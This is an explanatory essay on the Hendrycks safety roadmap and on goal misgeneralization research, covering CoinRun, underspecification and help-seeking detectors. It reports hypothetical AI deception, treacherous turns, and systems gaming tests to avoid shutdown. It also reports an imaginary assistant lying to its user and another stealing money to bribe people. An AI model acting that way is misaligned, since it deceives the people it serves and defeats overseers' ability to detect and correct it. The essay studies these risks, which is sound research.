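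In their section on robustness, Hendrycks and colleagues name ImageNet-C and WILDS as existing benchmarks and ask for harder ones. Their main concern is rare events. A self-driving car may encounter a stop sign printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer, and large amounts of driving data had not made cars robust to such cases. They want tests with extreme shifts that are difficult even for people, and environments where a system's outputs change what happens next.

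In the revised text, Hendrycks and colleagues then go beyond classification and ask researchers to consider "competent errors", in which an agent misgeneralizes and carries out the wrong routine. Their example is a digital assistant that knows how to book a flight with a credit card but picks the wrong destination. This is very nearly the problem of misgeneralized goals, and they place it under robustness, in the same section as ImageNet-C. In their conclusion, they warn that extreme events could cause systems to "misgeneralize and pursue incorrect goals" even if people manage to specify good objectives.

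They base their case for monitoring on high-reliability organizations, which run hazardous systems such as nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and air traffic control with relatively few disasters. They cite Thomas Dietterich's 2018 essay, *Robust artificial intelligence and robust human organizations*, for the record of these organizations. Dietterich, the other author of ImageNet-C, also gave feedback on the roadmap.

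Hendrycks and colleagues hold that safety depends on the people around a model as much as on the model. They expect that organizations may one day operate powerful AI systems, and that anomaly detectors, including OOD detectors, will warn staff of possible hazards. The detectors need to catch most anomalies while raising few false alarms, because operators who hear too many alarms stop responding to them. When unfamiliar inputs are rare, nearly all of a detector's alarms can be false. Staff also need to know where an anomaly came from and whether it is dangerous or trivial, which a single score like AUROC doesn't measure.

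### What Hendrycks told safety researchers

That autumn, Hendrycks explained the paper to a different audience in the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah's digest of alignment research. He wrote that the authors had avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks) "to prevent alienating readers". They had also left existential risks (those that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) implicit, hinted at them, or used the phrase "permanent catastrophe".

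He then listed how each problem in the paper relates to existential risk. For several of them, the reasons differ noticeably from the paper's main ones:

| Problem | Main reason in the roadmap | Reason in the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Rare and extreme events | Cars misread odd stop signs, and trading systems crash a market | Powerful agents could start "heavily optimizing the wrong thing" |
| Anomaly detection | Operators get warnings of hazards and misuse | Operators could detect deceptive or rogue AI systems and engineered pathogens |
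| Honest outputs | People get an accurate impression of what a model believes | Honest models are less able to carry out a treacherous turn |
| Hidden functions | An attacker could trick a face-recognition lock by wearing a chosen piece of jewellery | Methods for finding sudden changes in behaviour could help prevent a treacherous turn |

In a treacherous turn, an AI system cooperates while it is weak and acts against people once they can no longer stop it. Hendrycks called anomaly detection "an indispensable tool" and said he would have enjoyed discussing at length its connection to deceptive systems.

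The roadmap contains much of this reasoning in milder language. Hendrycks and colleagues describe simulated organisms that evolved to "play dead" while being monitored, and compare them to Volkswagen cars designed to evade emissions monitors. They say advanced agents might learn to deceive people because deception wins approval, and that anomaly detectors could help reveal it. They mention self-preservation and power-seeking as goals that may emerge unintentionally. The paper is fairly open about how AI systems might go wrong, and mainly leaves out how bad the result could be.

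The roadmap uses systems theory to introduce inner optimization, a concern in alignment research that training may produce a system with an objective different from the one its developers wrote down. Large systems break their objective into smaller goals for their parts, and those smaller goals can end up steering the whole. Hendrycks told the newsletter's readers that the authors chose this approach because they expected it to be more convincing to others.

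### The case for leaving it implicit

Hendrycks's main argument was that AI safety needed thousands of researchers, and he wanted more than a third of the machine learning community to work on it. He thought an agenda limited to AGI would not attract enough people in time, because most academics and many industry researchers would refuse to consider it. He also thought that researchers who would not act on existing risks were even less likely to act on unfamiliar ones. He therefore proposed to attract researchers with interesting problems and prestige instead of philosophical arguments.

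He expected a larger field to make safety methods cheaper and developers more likely to adopt them. He also expected it to accumulate many small improvements, which he considered necessary and more than a few researchers motivated by existential risk could achieve. He told the alignment community to stop sneering at people whose work helps with both near-term and long-term safety. The Alignment Newsletter also announced his new *ML Safety Newsletter*, which was meant to be "palatable" to machine learning researchers.

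His defence of studying ordinary deep learning applies directly to the benchmarks. He accepted that an existential catastrophe would probably require agents that make long series of competent decisions. But most machine learning researchers work on images and text, and he thought they could often study the relevant problems better there than in gridworlds (small artificial mazes) or simulated robots.

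It is less clear when this strategy began. Hendrycks wrote that he had begun brainstorming the roadmap's content five years earlier, which would be 2016, the year of his baseline for OOD detection. He probably had long-term safety in mind when he worked on ImageNet-C, which appeared in 2019. But his account of avoiding certain words concerns only the roadmap, so it isn't evidence of Dietterich's motives or those of the WILDS authors. It is a separate question whether the strategy helps explain why later research on distribution shift rarely discussed goals.

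### The link stated openly

In 2022, Hendrycks and a co-author published *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers already took existential risk seriously. The fifth post revisits many of the roadmap's problems "from the perspective of existential risk mitigation". It says that much of the paper's academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk.

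The roadmap and the post motivate research on honesty differently. The roadmap says that honest models would give the people monitoring them a more accurate impression of the models' beliefs. The post keeps that sentence almost word for word but moves it to a list of further motivations. Its first motivation is the danger that a model might deceive people about its plans until they can no longer correct its course. The research problem is the same in both, and a researcher could work on it for either reason.

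The post also separates robustness from alignment more sharply. Alignment now covers hazards that arise when models pursue the wrong goals, and robustness covers hazards from sources other than the model itself. In his doctoral thesis from the same year, Hendrycks likewise put his papers on distribution shift under "Reliability", separate from "Alignment". The flight-booking assistant's error fits both categories. It is a robustness problem because an unusual situation triggers it, and an alignment problem because the assistant pursues the wrong goal. A researcher who works on only one of the two could reasonably leave the error to researchers in the other.

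### Objections

People already working on AI safety disagreed about the roadmap's priorities. Hendrycks reported that knowledgeable readers often gave opposite advice, with some dismissing certain problems in the alignment section as unimportant and others considering the same problems the most critical. He and his coauthors tried to include most research directions, and added an appendix table assessing importance, tractability and neglectedness.

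The 2022 post lists criticisms of each research area, without endorsing all of them. One is that nobody should associate alignment with ethics, because ethics will intimidate technical researchers, and that it would be better to talk about people's preferences about tasks. Hendrycks makes the same argument for avoiding "AGI", but he wanted to keep ethics. He and his co-author prefer ethics partly because they expect preferences about particular tasks to be a poor guide when the world changes greatly. Describing a problem in more acceptable terms can therefore change which problem people work on.

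The same could happen with anomaly detection. An engineer who wants to protect a hospital can assume that an unfamiliar scan hasn't been disguised to look familiar. The roadmap warns that a deceptive model that plans well could become skilled at hiding its deception from monitors. A researcher who knows only the first purpose has no particular reason to test a detector against a system that is trying to evade it, and the standard OOD benchmarks contain no such system.

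Hendrycks and his co-author want safety research to avoid advancing general AI capabilities as far as possible, and they count work that simply raises ordinary accuracy as capabilities research. By that standard, much of the improvement on the shift benchmarks would not count as safety progress, because it came from higher ordinary accuracy. An engineer choosing a classifier for foggy conditions would welcome the improvement whatever its cause, but someone funding the work to reduce catastrophic risk would have to ask whether the improvement would have happened anyway.

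Hendrycks described the strategy publicly within months. It can work without every researcher sharing his motives, as long as work done for ordinary reasons also helps with the dangerous cases. This is plausible for a detector that can recognize unfamiliar situations, because a hospital and the operators of a powerful agent would both need one. It is less plausible for competent errors, such as the flight-booking assistant choosing the wrong destination. The assistant can make that mistake because it takes actions towards some end. The models in ImageNet-C and WILDS only label inputs or predict values, so neither benchmark could include such a mistake.

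## What is goal misgeneralization, and why can a test score hide it?

Goal misgeneralization happens when an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues an unintended goal, even though its training feedback was correct. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character dodges enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level.

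### Running past the coin

The agent starts at the left of the level and sees only the screen's pixels. Reaching the coin earns 10 points and ends the game, and nothing else earns points. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on 100,000 program-generated levels, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing a few sequences of moves. It had to learn to deal with enemies and obstacles in general, and it did. But in every training level the coin was beside the end wall, so heading for the coin and heading right led to the same spot.

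The agent might have been aiming for the end wall or simply going as far right as possible, and it took another experiment to find out which. The training method uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and the coin made no clear difference to them. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. An actor aiming for the wall should have stopped there, but this one ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, so "go right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall".

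### Two failures with the same score

A CoinRun agent can also fail by losing its skill. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues give the example of changing the picture's contrast, which is also one of the corruptions in ImageNet-C. An agent that can't make sense of the picture may get stuck at the first obstacle and score 0, the same score as an agent that clears every obstacle but runs past the coin to the far wall.

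Averaging over many levels doesn't help. These are invented results for 100 levels of each test:

| | Contrast changed, coin at the end | Contrast normal, coin moved |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the coin | 20 | 20 |
| Reaches the end without the coin | 0 | 75 |
| Gets stuck or dies | 80 | 5 |
| Average score | 2 | 2 |

When the coin is moved, the agent still gets 20 coins because some happen to lie in its path. A developer who saw only the averages might conclude that the agent needs more practice at getting through difficult levels. Practice with varied pictures would probably help after the change of contrast, but when the coin is moved, more practice on the old levels would only make the agent better at reaching the place where the coin used to be.

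Many other tests would not reveal the wrong goal. The agent gets nearly full marks on new levels with the coin at the end. If developers change the background or add unfamiliar enemies but leave the coin at the end, a sufficiently skilled agent keeps its high score whichever goal it has learned. Even dozens of such tests would measure the agent's skill without identifying its goal.

### Mazes, keys and a few random coins

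Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of failure in three other games. In one, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the agent could not learn to find it by position. The test maze contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. The agent usually went for the gem (89% of the time in 102 trials), so it had learned to follow the colour more than the shape. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the designers wanted it to seek yellow things or diagonal lines, and nothing in its training showed which they meant.

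The third game rewarded the agent for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Chests were twice as common as keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test, keys were twice as common as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. One likely reason is that an agent picks up keys more often than it opens chests, so pursuing keys is easier to learn.

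When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the CoinRun agent missed it much less often, and more random coins helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Their agents learned to find coins anywhere in the level after training with coins scattered over only the last fifth of it. The mouse needed more variety, and kept using location as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region of the maze.

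In each case, the researchers knew which feature to vary because they had set up the problem themselves. Shah and colleagues point out that developers often fail to include the right kind of variety even in image classification, a comparatively simple task.

### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of an agent's behaviour. According to one, the agent is pursuing some goal. According to the other, it is a "device" that follows a fixed rule, such as "turn left at a wall". For a path τ through the environment, the probability under the goal explanation is

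p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R),

where R is a possible goal, η(R) is how plausible that goal was in advance, and p(τ | R) is how likely an agent with that goal would be to take the path. They calculate p_device(τ) in the same way, but with rules instead of goals. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and, on average, p_agent is larger than p_device. Bayes' rule then gives the most likely goals.

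Langosco and colleagues tested the method on paths they had constructed in a small grid world. One path always took the shortest route to the place where the goal used to be, and the method assigned a 99.99% probability that it was goal-directed. Another path wandered at random unless it happened to cross a memorized route, and its probability was about 7%. The method therefore separated the two failures correctly, but this was an easy case because the only possible goals were squares on the grid. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that in complex environments the possible goals are hard to list and the calculation quickly becomes impractical.

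Shah and colleagues add a requirement that the system could have achieved the intended goal. By their definition, goal misgeneralization occurs if, in the new setting:

- the system has the capabilities it needs for the intended goal
- its behaviour doesn't achieve that goal
- its behaviour does fit some other goal that it also pursued successfully in training.

A system has a capability if developers could bring it out with a little more training or a better prompt, much faster than by training a new system from scratch.

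The two definitions can conflict. Suppose a display fault makes the coin invisible and the agent runs to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues would count this as goal misgeneralization, because the agent acts towards a goal and scores badly. Shah and colleagues would probably call it a capability failure, because a little tuning can't teach an agent to head for something it can't see. Their definition seems closer to what people mean by a wrong goal, but it depends on how much tuning counts as "a little", and they call it provisional.

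It also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, ten example dialogues in which it had to ask the user for the values of two unknown letters before working out a sum. When they gave it "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it often asked "What's 6?" before answering. It had apparently learned to ask at least one question first. Neither definition requires a system to want anything or to have a goal written down inside it.

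Goal misgeneralization is different from giving a system the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists both as ways for AI systems to become misaligned. As an example of a wrong goal, it cites an experiment in which the feedback rewarded the wrong thing, so systems became better at convincing people that their answers were right but no more accurate. In CoinRun, the reward was correct throughout, but the agent scored badly by that reward once the coin had moved.

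Goal misgeneralization can be hard to tell apart from training that rewarded the wrong behavior. InstructGPT, an early chatbot model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to be informative on harmless questions and wrongly extended this to harmful ones. But the people who rated its answers in training had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded answers like this one. Shah and colleagues leave open which explanation is correct.

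### Scoring below an agent that does nothing

A competent agent with the wrong goal can do worse than one with no skill. Shah and colleagues show this with an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from game to game. It gains a point for each correct sphere and loses one for each mistake. In training, an expert bot often visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow the bot.

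Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always used a wrong order. The agent followed it past all the obstacles just as skilfully, and its score kept falling. An agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. The trained agent could see its own past rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the problem and try another order.

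For comparison, they also turned the agent's view upside down. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a capability failure. Because this game has penalties, the score can sometimes distinguish a capability failure from goal misgeneralization. A score far below what random movement would get suggests that the agent is doing something systematic. CoinRun has no penalties, so an agent can't score below 0 however efficiently it pursues the wrong goal.

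The sphere-following agent came from a project on how agents learn from one another and wasn't designed to demonstrate this problem, so it is better evidence than CoinRun that wrong goals can arise by accident. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many of their other examples were built to show the failure and are little help in estimating how common it is.

### Underspecification

A problem is underspecified when several solutions fit it equally well. For example, x + y = 10 doesn't determine x. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, apply this idea to training. A training process is underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. Those models may behave quite differently on other data, and developers can't use the ordinary test score to choose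 between them.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the network ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in the random numbers used in training. On ordinary photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On the most heavily pixelated images in ImageNet-C, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. For the strongest change of contrast, the standard deviation was 0.8 points. Copies that did slightly better on ordinary photographs were not reliably better on damaged ones. Larger networks first trained on 300 million images were more accurate, but their accuracy still varied much more on damaged images than on ordinary ones.

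A model may also use a shortcut because the shortcut is the best way to predict the training labels. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The doctors may have known things the photographs didn't show, in which case the most accurate classifier for those photographs had to use the ink. CoinRun is different because an agent that headed for the coin would have scored just as well in training as one that headed to the right.

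Shah and colleagues give a small example where we can calculate the tie exactly. An assistant that books flights for Alice learns from her past choices. It scores each flight by adding up weights for cost, stops and flying at night. Alice's true weights are −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for each stop and −3 for a night flight. The assistant learns +1, −5 and +2. The last two rows of the table show an invented new choice.

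| | Cost | Stops | Night | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past choice: flight she took | 7 | 0 | yes | −10 | 9 |
| Past choice: alternative | 4 | 1 | yes | −12 | 1 |
| Past choice: alternative | 8 | 1 | no | −13 | 3 |
| New choice: cheap day flight | 4 | 0 | no | −4 | 4 |
| New choice: expensive night flight | 9 | 0 | yes | −12 | 11 |

For both past choices in the example, both sets of weights give the highest score to the flight Alice took. The assistant has predicted her choices perfectly, yet its weights imply that she likes expensive night flights. The only preference it has learned correctly is that she dislikes stops, because every flight she turned down in the training data had one. When both new flights are non-stop, it picks the one she likes less.

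Underspecification alone doesn't determine which solution a system will learn. D'Amour and colleagues found that models trained with different random seeds behaved differently, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agents learned the wrong goal whatever their random starting point. Something about the networks or the training method must have made "go right" easier to learn than "go to the coin". If so, a developer could train ten CoinRun agents and check that they behave alike without discovering that all ten have the wrong goal.

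### When two goals tie in training

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result about goals that training cannot distinguish. Suppose that in every situation available for training, the same behaviour is best for both the intended goal and some other goal, but in some new situation, whatever is best for the other goal is very bad for the intended one. If the training process could return any agent that performs perfectly in training, it could return one that skilfully pursues the other goal in the new situation.

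An agent that always does what is best for the unintended goal also performs perfectly in training, because the two goals agree there. A training process that treats all perfect performers alike can therefore select that agent. The result doesn't establish how likely this is. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and might favour the intended goal.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when that goal earns slightly less reward in training than the intended one. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a world with monsters, where shields gave protection but no reward. Each training game lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In games of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters early and then kept collecting shields instead of apples. Its training had contained enough information to show that only apples earned points, but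 an agent that valued shields for their own sake did nearly as well, so training didn't correct the wrong goal. An agent trained on games of 100 steps, which included long periods without monsters, didn't have this problem.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out how rare the revealing situations have to be for training to accept a policy with the wrong goal. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner does as well as possible in the other 99%, so its average score is at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training may stop at any policy within 0.01 of the best, it may stop at this one. The same policy does very badly when the cheese is away from the corner in nearly every maze the mouse meets in use.

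This is also only a claim about what can happen, so it is compatible with the large improvement from placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels. An agent that ignored the coin in those levels would have lost up to 2% of its reward, which was evidently enough to influence training.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training the agent on levels chosen by a second program, which looks for those where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. A mouse that ignores cheese does worst when the cheese is far from the corner, so the program will keep producing such levels until the mouse changes its behaviour. They prove that an ideal version of this training avoids goal misgeneralization, assuming developers can create levels that expose a wrong goal and give correct rewards in them. In their experiments, existing methods of this type did better than ordinary training but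 still sometimes produced agents with the wrong goal.

CoinRun's designers could always see where the coin was, but for some tasks nobody can give those rewards. Friedl and colleagues describe a system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Suppose the engineer labels only code that is easy enough to judge, and labels all of it correctly. The goals "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" then give the same answers throughout training. Their answers differ when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to find, but the engineer can't label that code correctly. Friedl and colleagues conclude that perfect feedback during training can't guarantee an honest system if the training process doesn't distinguish between equally capable agents.

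### Is this a separate problem?

Goal misgeneralization is arguably ordinary distribution shift under a new name. Researchers already used the term "shortcut learning" for models that rely on cues that stop working in new settings, and D'Amour and colleagues had connected it to underspecification. Shah and colleagues themselves classify goal misgeneralization as one kind of robustness failure.

Shah and colleagues also reinterpret well-known mistakes in image classification as wrong goals. They cite a study in which other researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on pictures where every wolf was in snow, and it learned to label any picture that contained snow "wolf". Shah and colleagues say this can be interpreted as a misgeneralized goal of detecting snow. A sceptic could reply that if relying on snow fully explains the classifier's mistakes, then relying on position might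 fully explain the CoinRun agent's, in which case the word "goal" adds nothing.

The sceptic can also object that any behaviour fits some goal, if the goal can be as odd as "do exactly what this system does". An agent stuck in a corner would then have the goal of being there, and every capability failure would count as a wrong goal. One could equally say that the CoinRun agent lacks the capability to go to coins. The comparison with devices was meant to rule out such empty goals, but it works only when researchers can list the plausible goals and rules beforehand.

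The best reply is that talking about goals helps predict what an agent will do. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. They then put each agent in new mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first. Training had not required the agents to have consistent preferences between these objects.

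Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, much like a chess rating. If objects A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0, the agent should choose A over B about 73% of the time and A over C about 88%. They calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the agent's choices in the rest. In 89.7% of cases, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often, compared with 50% for guessing. Preferences also depended on training history, and agents that had learned to pursue one object and later trained on another often still valued features of the first.

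This is good evidence that the agents behaved coherently in new situations, but weaker evidence that they had goals in any richer sense, because an agent merely attracted to certain shapes and colours would behave in much the same way. The results also gave no general rule for which feature an agent will follow. Shape usually mattered more than colour for Brown and Young's agents, whereas the agent in the earlier maze experiment preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

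Abdel Sadek and colleagues distinguish the two ideas differently, saying that shortcut learning usually refers to a shortcut in what a system does, while goal misgeneralization involves a shortcut in what it is trying to achieve. A mouse that had memorized "up, up, right" would get stuck in a new maze. The mouse that pursues the corner finds a new route to the corner, so a developer who knows its goal can predict where it will end up, even without having seen the maze.

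### Does competence make it more dangerous?

The other main argument for treating the problem separately is that agents that use their skills for the wrong purpose pose different risks from agents that stop doing anything useful. Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey made this argument in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an early summary of the CoinRun work. The later paper adds that a capable agent can bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents.

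Accidents caused by incompetence can also kill people, so "only" is too strong. A car that can't see in fog is dangerous whether or not it has a goal. The argument is stronger if it is about what happens as systems improve. Greater capability tends to reduce the danger from fog, but it can make an agent with the wrong goal more harmful.

Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary assistant that arranges Alice's social life. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, she always met her friends in restaurants, and the assistant learned to book restaurants. During the pandemic, it knows that she would rather have a video call, but it still tries to book a table, and it falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the virus. Because the assistant already knows what Alice wants, knowing her better would only help it persuade her to eat out. This differs from the failures under distribution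 shift described in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, where perfect beliefs would lead to correct behaviour.

Shah and colleagues' most worrying case is a system that has the wrong goal and understands that its developers will shut it down if it misbehaves. It has a reason to behave perfectly in training and every test, so its scores would match those of a system with the intended goal. Shah and colleagues had no real example of this. They also tell a story in which a programming assistant steals billions of dollars to bribe people into accepting its code. They call the story quite implausible as written, but know of no technical reason why such a catastrophe couldn't happen.

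The argument about harm does not depend on the underlying cause being new. Training data that fits two rules equally well can produce either a network that fails on pixelated photographs or an agent that runs past a coin. But an engineer deciding what to test and how much damage to expect should treat the two failures differently.

### Goals or generalization?

Alignment researchers have long disagreed about how much weight to put on goals. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019), a short note related to work on learned optimization, distinguished two ways a system can fail in new situations. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) presented the first experiments, a year before the conference paper. The accompanying discussion contrasted an objective-focused approach with a generalization-focused one.

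The objective-focused approach asks whether a system has adopted the right goal. It divides the work into choosing a training objective that would be good in every situation and making sure the system pursues it. This approach makes most sense if advanced systems contain something like a search process that compares possible plans against an internal goal. *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* explains that Evan Hubinger, a leading proponent, thinks the most important catastrophes would be intentional, meaning that they would come from a wrong goal, either in the training objective or inside the system. But a capable system might instead run on a large mixture of habits that worked well in training, in which case looking for a single goal would be misguided.

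In the generalization-focused approach, developers first need good behaviour in the situations they can train on, and then at least acceptable behaviour everywhere else. A system's goals matter only as far as they help predict what it will do. This avoids difficult questions about the network's internals, and it fits how developers work, because they can only check behaviour in situations they can create. However, it makes the boundary between lost skill and a wrong goal less clear. Failures lie on a spectrum between the two, with the agent stuck in a corner near the lost-skill end and the agent running past the coin near the wrong-goal end.

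People who take either approach consider competent pursuit of the wrong goal the most important failure, and for CoinRun they would recommend moving the coin. They differ more over a system that has behaved well in every test its developers could think of. Those who take the objective-focused approach would still want to look inside the network for the goal it is using. Those who take the generalization-focused approach could also find that useful, but would mainly want to know how the system behaves in situations unlike any of those tests.

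## Can detectors and new shift tests catch a wrong goal?

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs have done poorly at catching the CoinRun agent's wrong goal. In the first direct test, no detector beat asking for help at random, and in a follow-up only a very simple detector did. Tests that make an agent choose between possible goals have revealed more, but researchers have mostly run them in small mazes and video games. The newer shift tests for language-model agents measure competence and caution but don't score goals separately.

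### Asking for help in CoinRun

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether an agent could avoid the CoinRun mistake by noticing that something had changed and asking for help. They trained one agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, and a second, to act as the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with the coin moved. At each step, a detector decided whether the agent or the expert chose the move.

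Almost any help from the expert raises the score, so a higher score doesn't show that a detector detected the coin. Trinh and colleagues therefore compared the methods at the same rate of requests for help.

Five of their detectors used the agent's uncertainty about its next move. One had the agent ask for help when the probability of the most likely move was low, which is the softmax baseline applied to moves instead of labels. All five did better than never asking for help, with no significant difference between them. But the agent rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level. It mostly asked once it had reached the far wall and found no coin there, so the request usually came after the mistake.

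Moving the coins had little effect on the agent's confidence. Trinh and colleagues set each threshold using the training levels, so a 20% threshold would flag the least confident 20% of steps there. On the levels with moved coins, the same threshold again flagged very close to 20% of steps. If the agent had been generally less confident on the new levels, that share would have risen.

They also tried Deep SVDD, an established anomaly detector that learns to map familiar inputs into as small a sphere as possible, then flags inputs that land far from the centre. One version took the screen as input and barely beat the confidence scores, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. Another used the features in the agent's network and did better, but its requests had no relation to whether a coin was in the middle of the level.

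In the last test, the agent asked the expert for help with a fixed probability at every step, whatever was on the screen. This random rule clearly beat the confidence scores and roughly matched Deep SVDD. It probably did well because it spread the requests over the whole level, so the expert could steer the agent before it passed the coin.

### Why the detectors missed the coin

To find out how good a rule could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two directly on levels with moved coins, which a developer would not normally have. Both did far better than the detectors and the random rule, and even better than the expert playing alone.

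The rule that took the screen as input requested help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The rule that took only the agent's features as input requested help 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. It had learned to request help near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's features probably don't represent the coin at all. This evidence is indirect, because a rule may not use all the information in its inputs, but it fits Langosco and colleagues' earlier finding that the coin made no clear difference to the critic's estimates.

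If that is right, no detector that relies on the agent's features could detect that the coin had moved. The agent could collect every coin in training by running right, so the network did not need to encode the coin's position. The cat-and-truck classifier had a similar problem with dogs.

A detector that takes the screen as input can in principle register the coin, but everything on the screen, including coins, ledges and walls, is familiar from training. The coin no longer marks the end of the level, so the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end now lead the agent to different places. A new background would change far more pixels without separating these goals.

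Even a perfect detector of new situations would not identify a wrong goal. A detector that takes only the screen as input gives the same score whether the agent has learned to get the coin or to run right. Its alarm could still be useful, because either agent could stop and let someone check. But to find out which goal the agent has learned, a developer must watch what it does next.

### When the expert keeps control

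Czempin and colleagues (2026) repeated the CoinRun test but had the expert play the rest of the level after the agent's first request for help. Plaut's research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, reports that two simple methods did best. In one, the agent asked for help when the probability of its most likely move was low. In the other, called Heuristic, it asked with a fixed probability q at every step. Deep SVDD and a detector based on several models did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether the expert should play it.

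Heuristic works much like a rule to ask when a level is taking too long. The chance that the agent has asked by step t is

1 − (1 − q)^t.

With q = 1%, for example, the chance that the agent has received help is about 39% after 50 steps and 87% after 200. An agent that finds the coin quickly will often finish without help, while one waiting at the far wall will almost certainly get help eventually. The rule doesn't use information about the coin or the agent's confidence.

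The change in design probably also explains why the confidence score did better in the second study. In the first study, an agent that asked for help at the wall received one move from the expert and could then run straight back. In the second, a single request was enough for the expert to go and get the coin.

This works only because running to the wall does no harm. Plaut suggests changing CoinRun so that the agent dies when it reaches the wrong goal. Any method in which the agent asks for help only after the mistake would then fail. The scores were also a weak sign of the problem, since even the unaided agent averaged more than 8 points out of 10, presumably because many of the coins lay in its path.

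Random requests for help have done surprisingly well under other kinds of shift too. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods of asking for help in 19 environments, including grid worlds, video games and simulated robot arms. They subtracted a penalty from the agent's score for each request and averaged the results over a range of penalties. No method came first in more than three environments. Asking at random, with a well-chosen probability, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Simple confidence scores did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19.

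Those environments mostly test for lost skill. The CoinRun levels, for example, differ in difficulty, so an agent may need help with harder obstacles whatever its goal. But one result supports the explanation for the missed coin. Danesh and colleagues also used the test environments themselves to train rules for when to ask for help. In 15 of the 19 environments, rules given the agent's surroundings did better than rules given only its internal features or move probabilities. Agents trained only to work alone apparently learn little that would help them decide when to ask.

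### Caution as a research programme

Plaut argues that many safety failures are failures to generalize, and that developers can't prevent them all by training on more situations. Suppose a robot learns to make coffee on a counter that is always clear, and then finds a vase in the way. Nothing in its training indicates whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. More skill wouldn't give it the answer, so the robot should recognize that it doesn't know and ask, or do something safe until help arrives.

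Plaut and co-authors have proved that asking a human or AI mentor for help can work in an idealized setting, even when some mistakes are permanent. In the long run, their algorithm does almost as well as the mentor, while the share of steps on which it asks for help falls towards zero. No algorithm could guarantee this without help or some other assumption. For example, if one of two identical-looking doors leads to lasting success and the other to lasting failure, an agent can't test either door without risking permanent failure.

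The proof assumes the agent can calculate exactly how similar its situation is to earlier ones, and that what it learned carries over to similar situations. CoinRun shows why this is hard in practice. By most simple measures, a screen with a moved coin is very similar to a training screen, but the right move may be different. The agent would need a measure that weights the coin's position heavily, and nothing in its training favored learning one.

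Plaut accepts the objection that an agent with a bad goal wouldn't ask for help if it expected people to stop it. The method is meant to be part of training an agent that is unsure of its true objective and so has a reason to ask, not to catch an agent that is already working against its developers. It is therefore a way to reduce the risk of a wrong goal, and developers would still need another way to find one.

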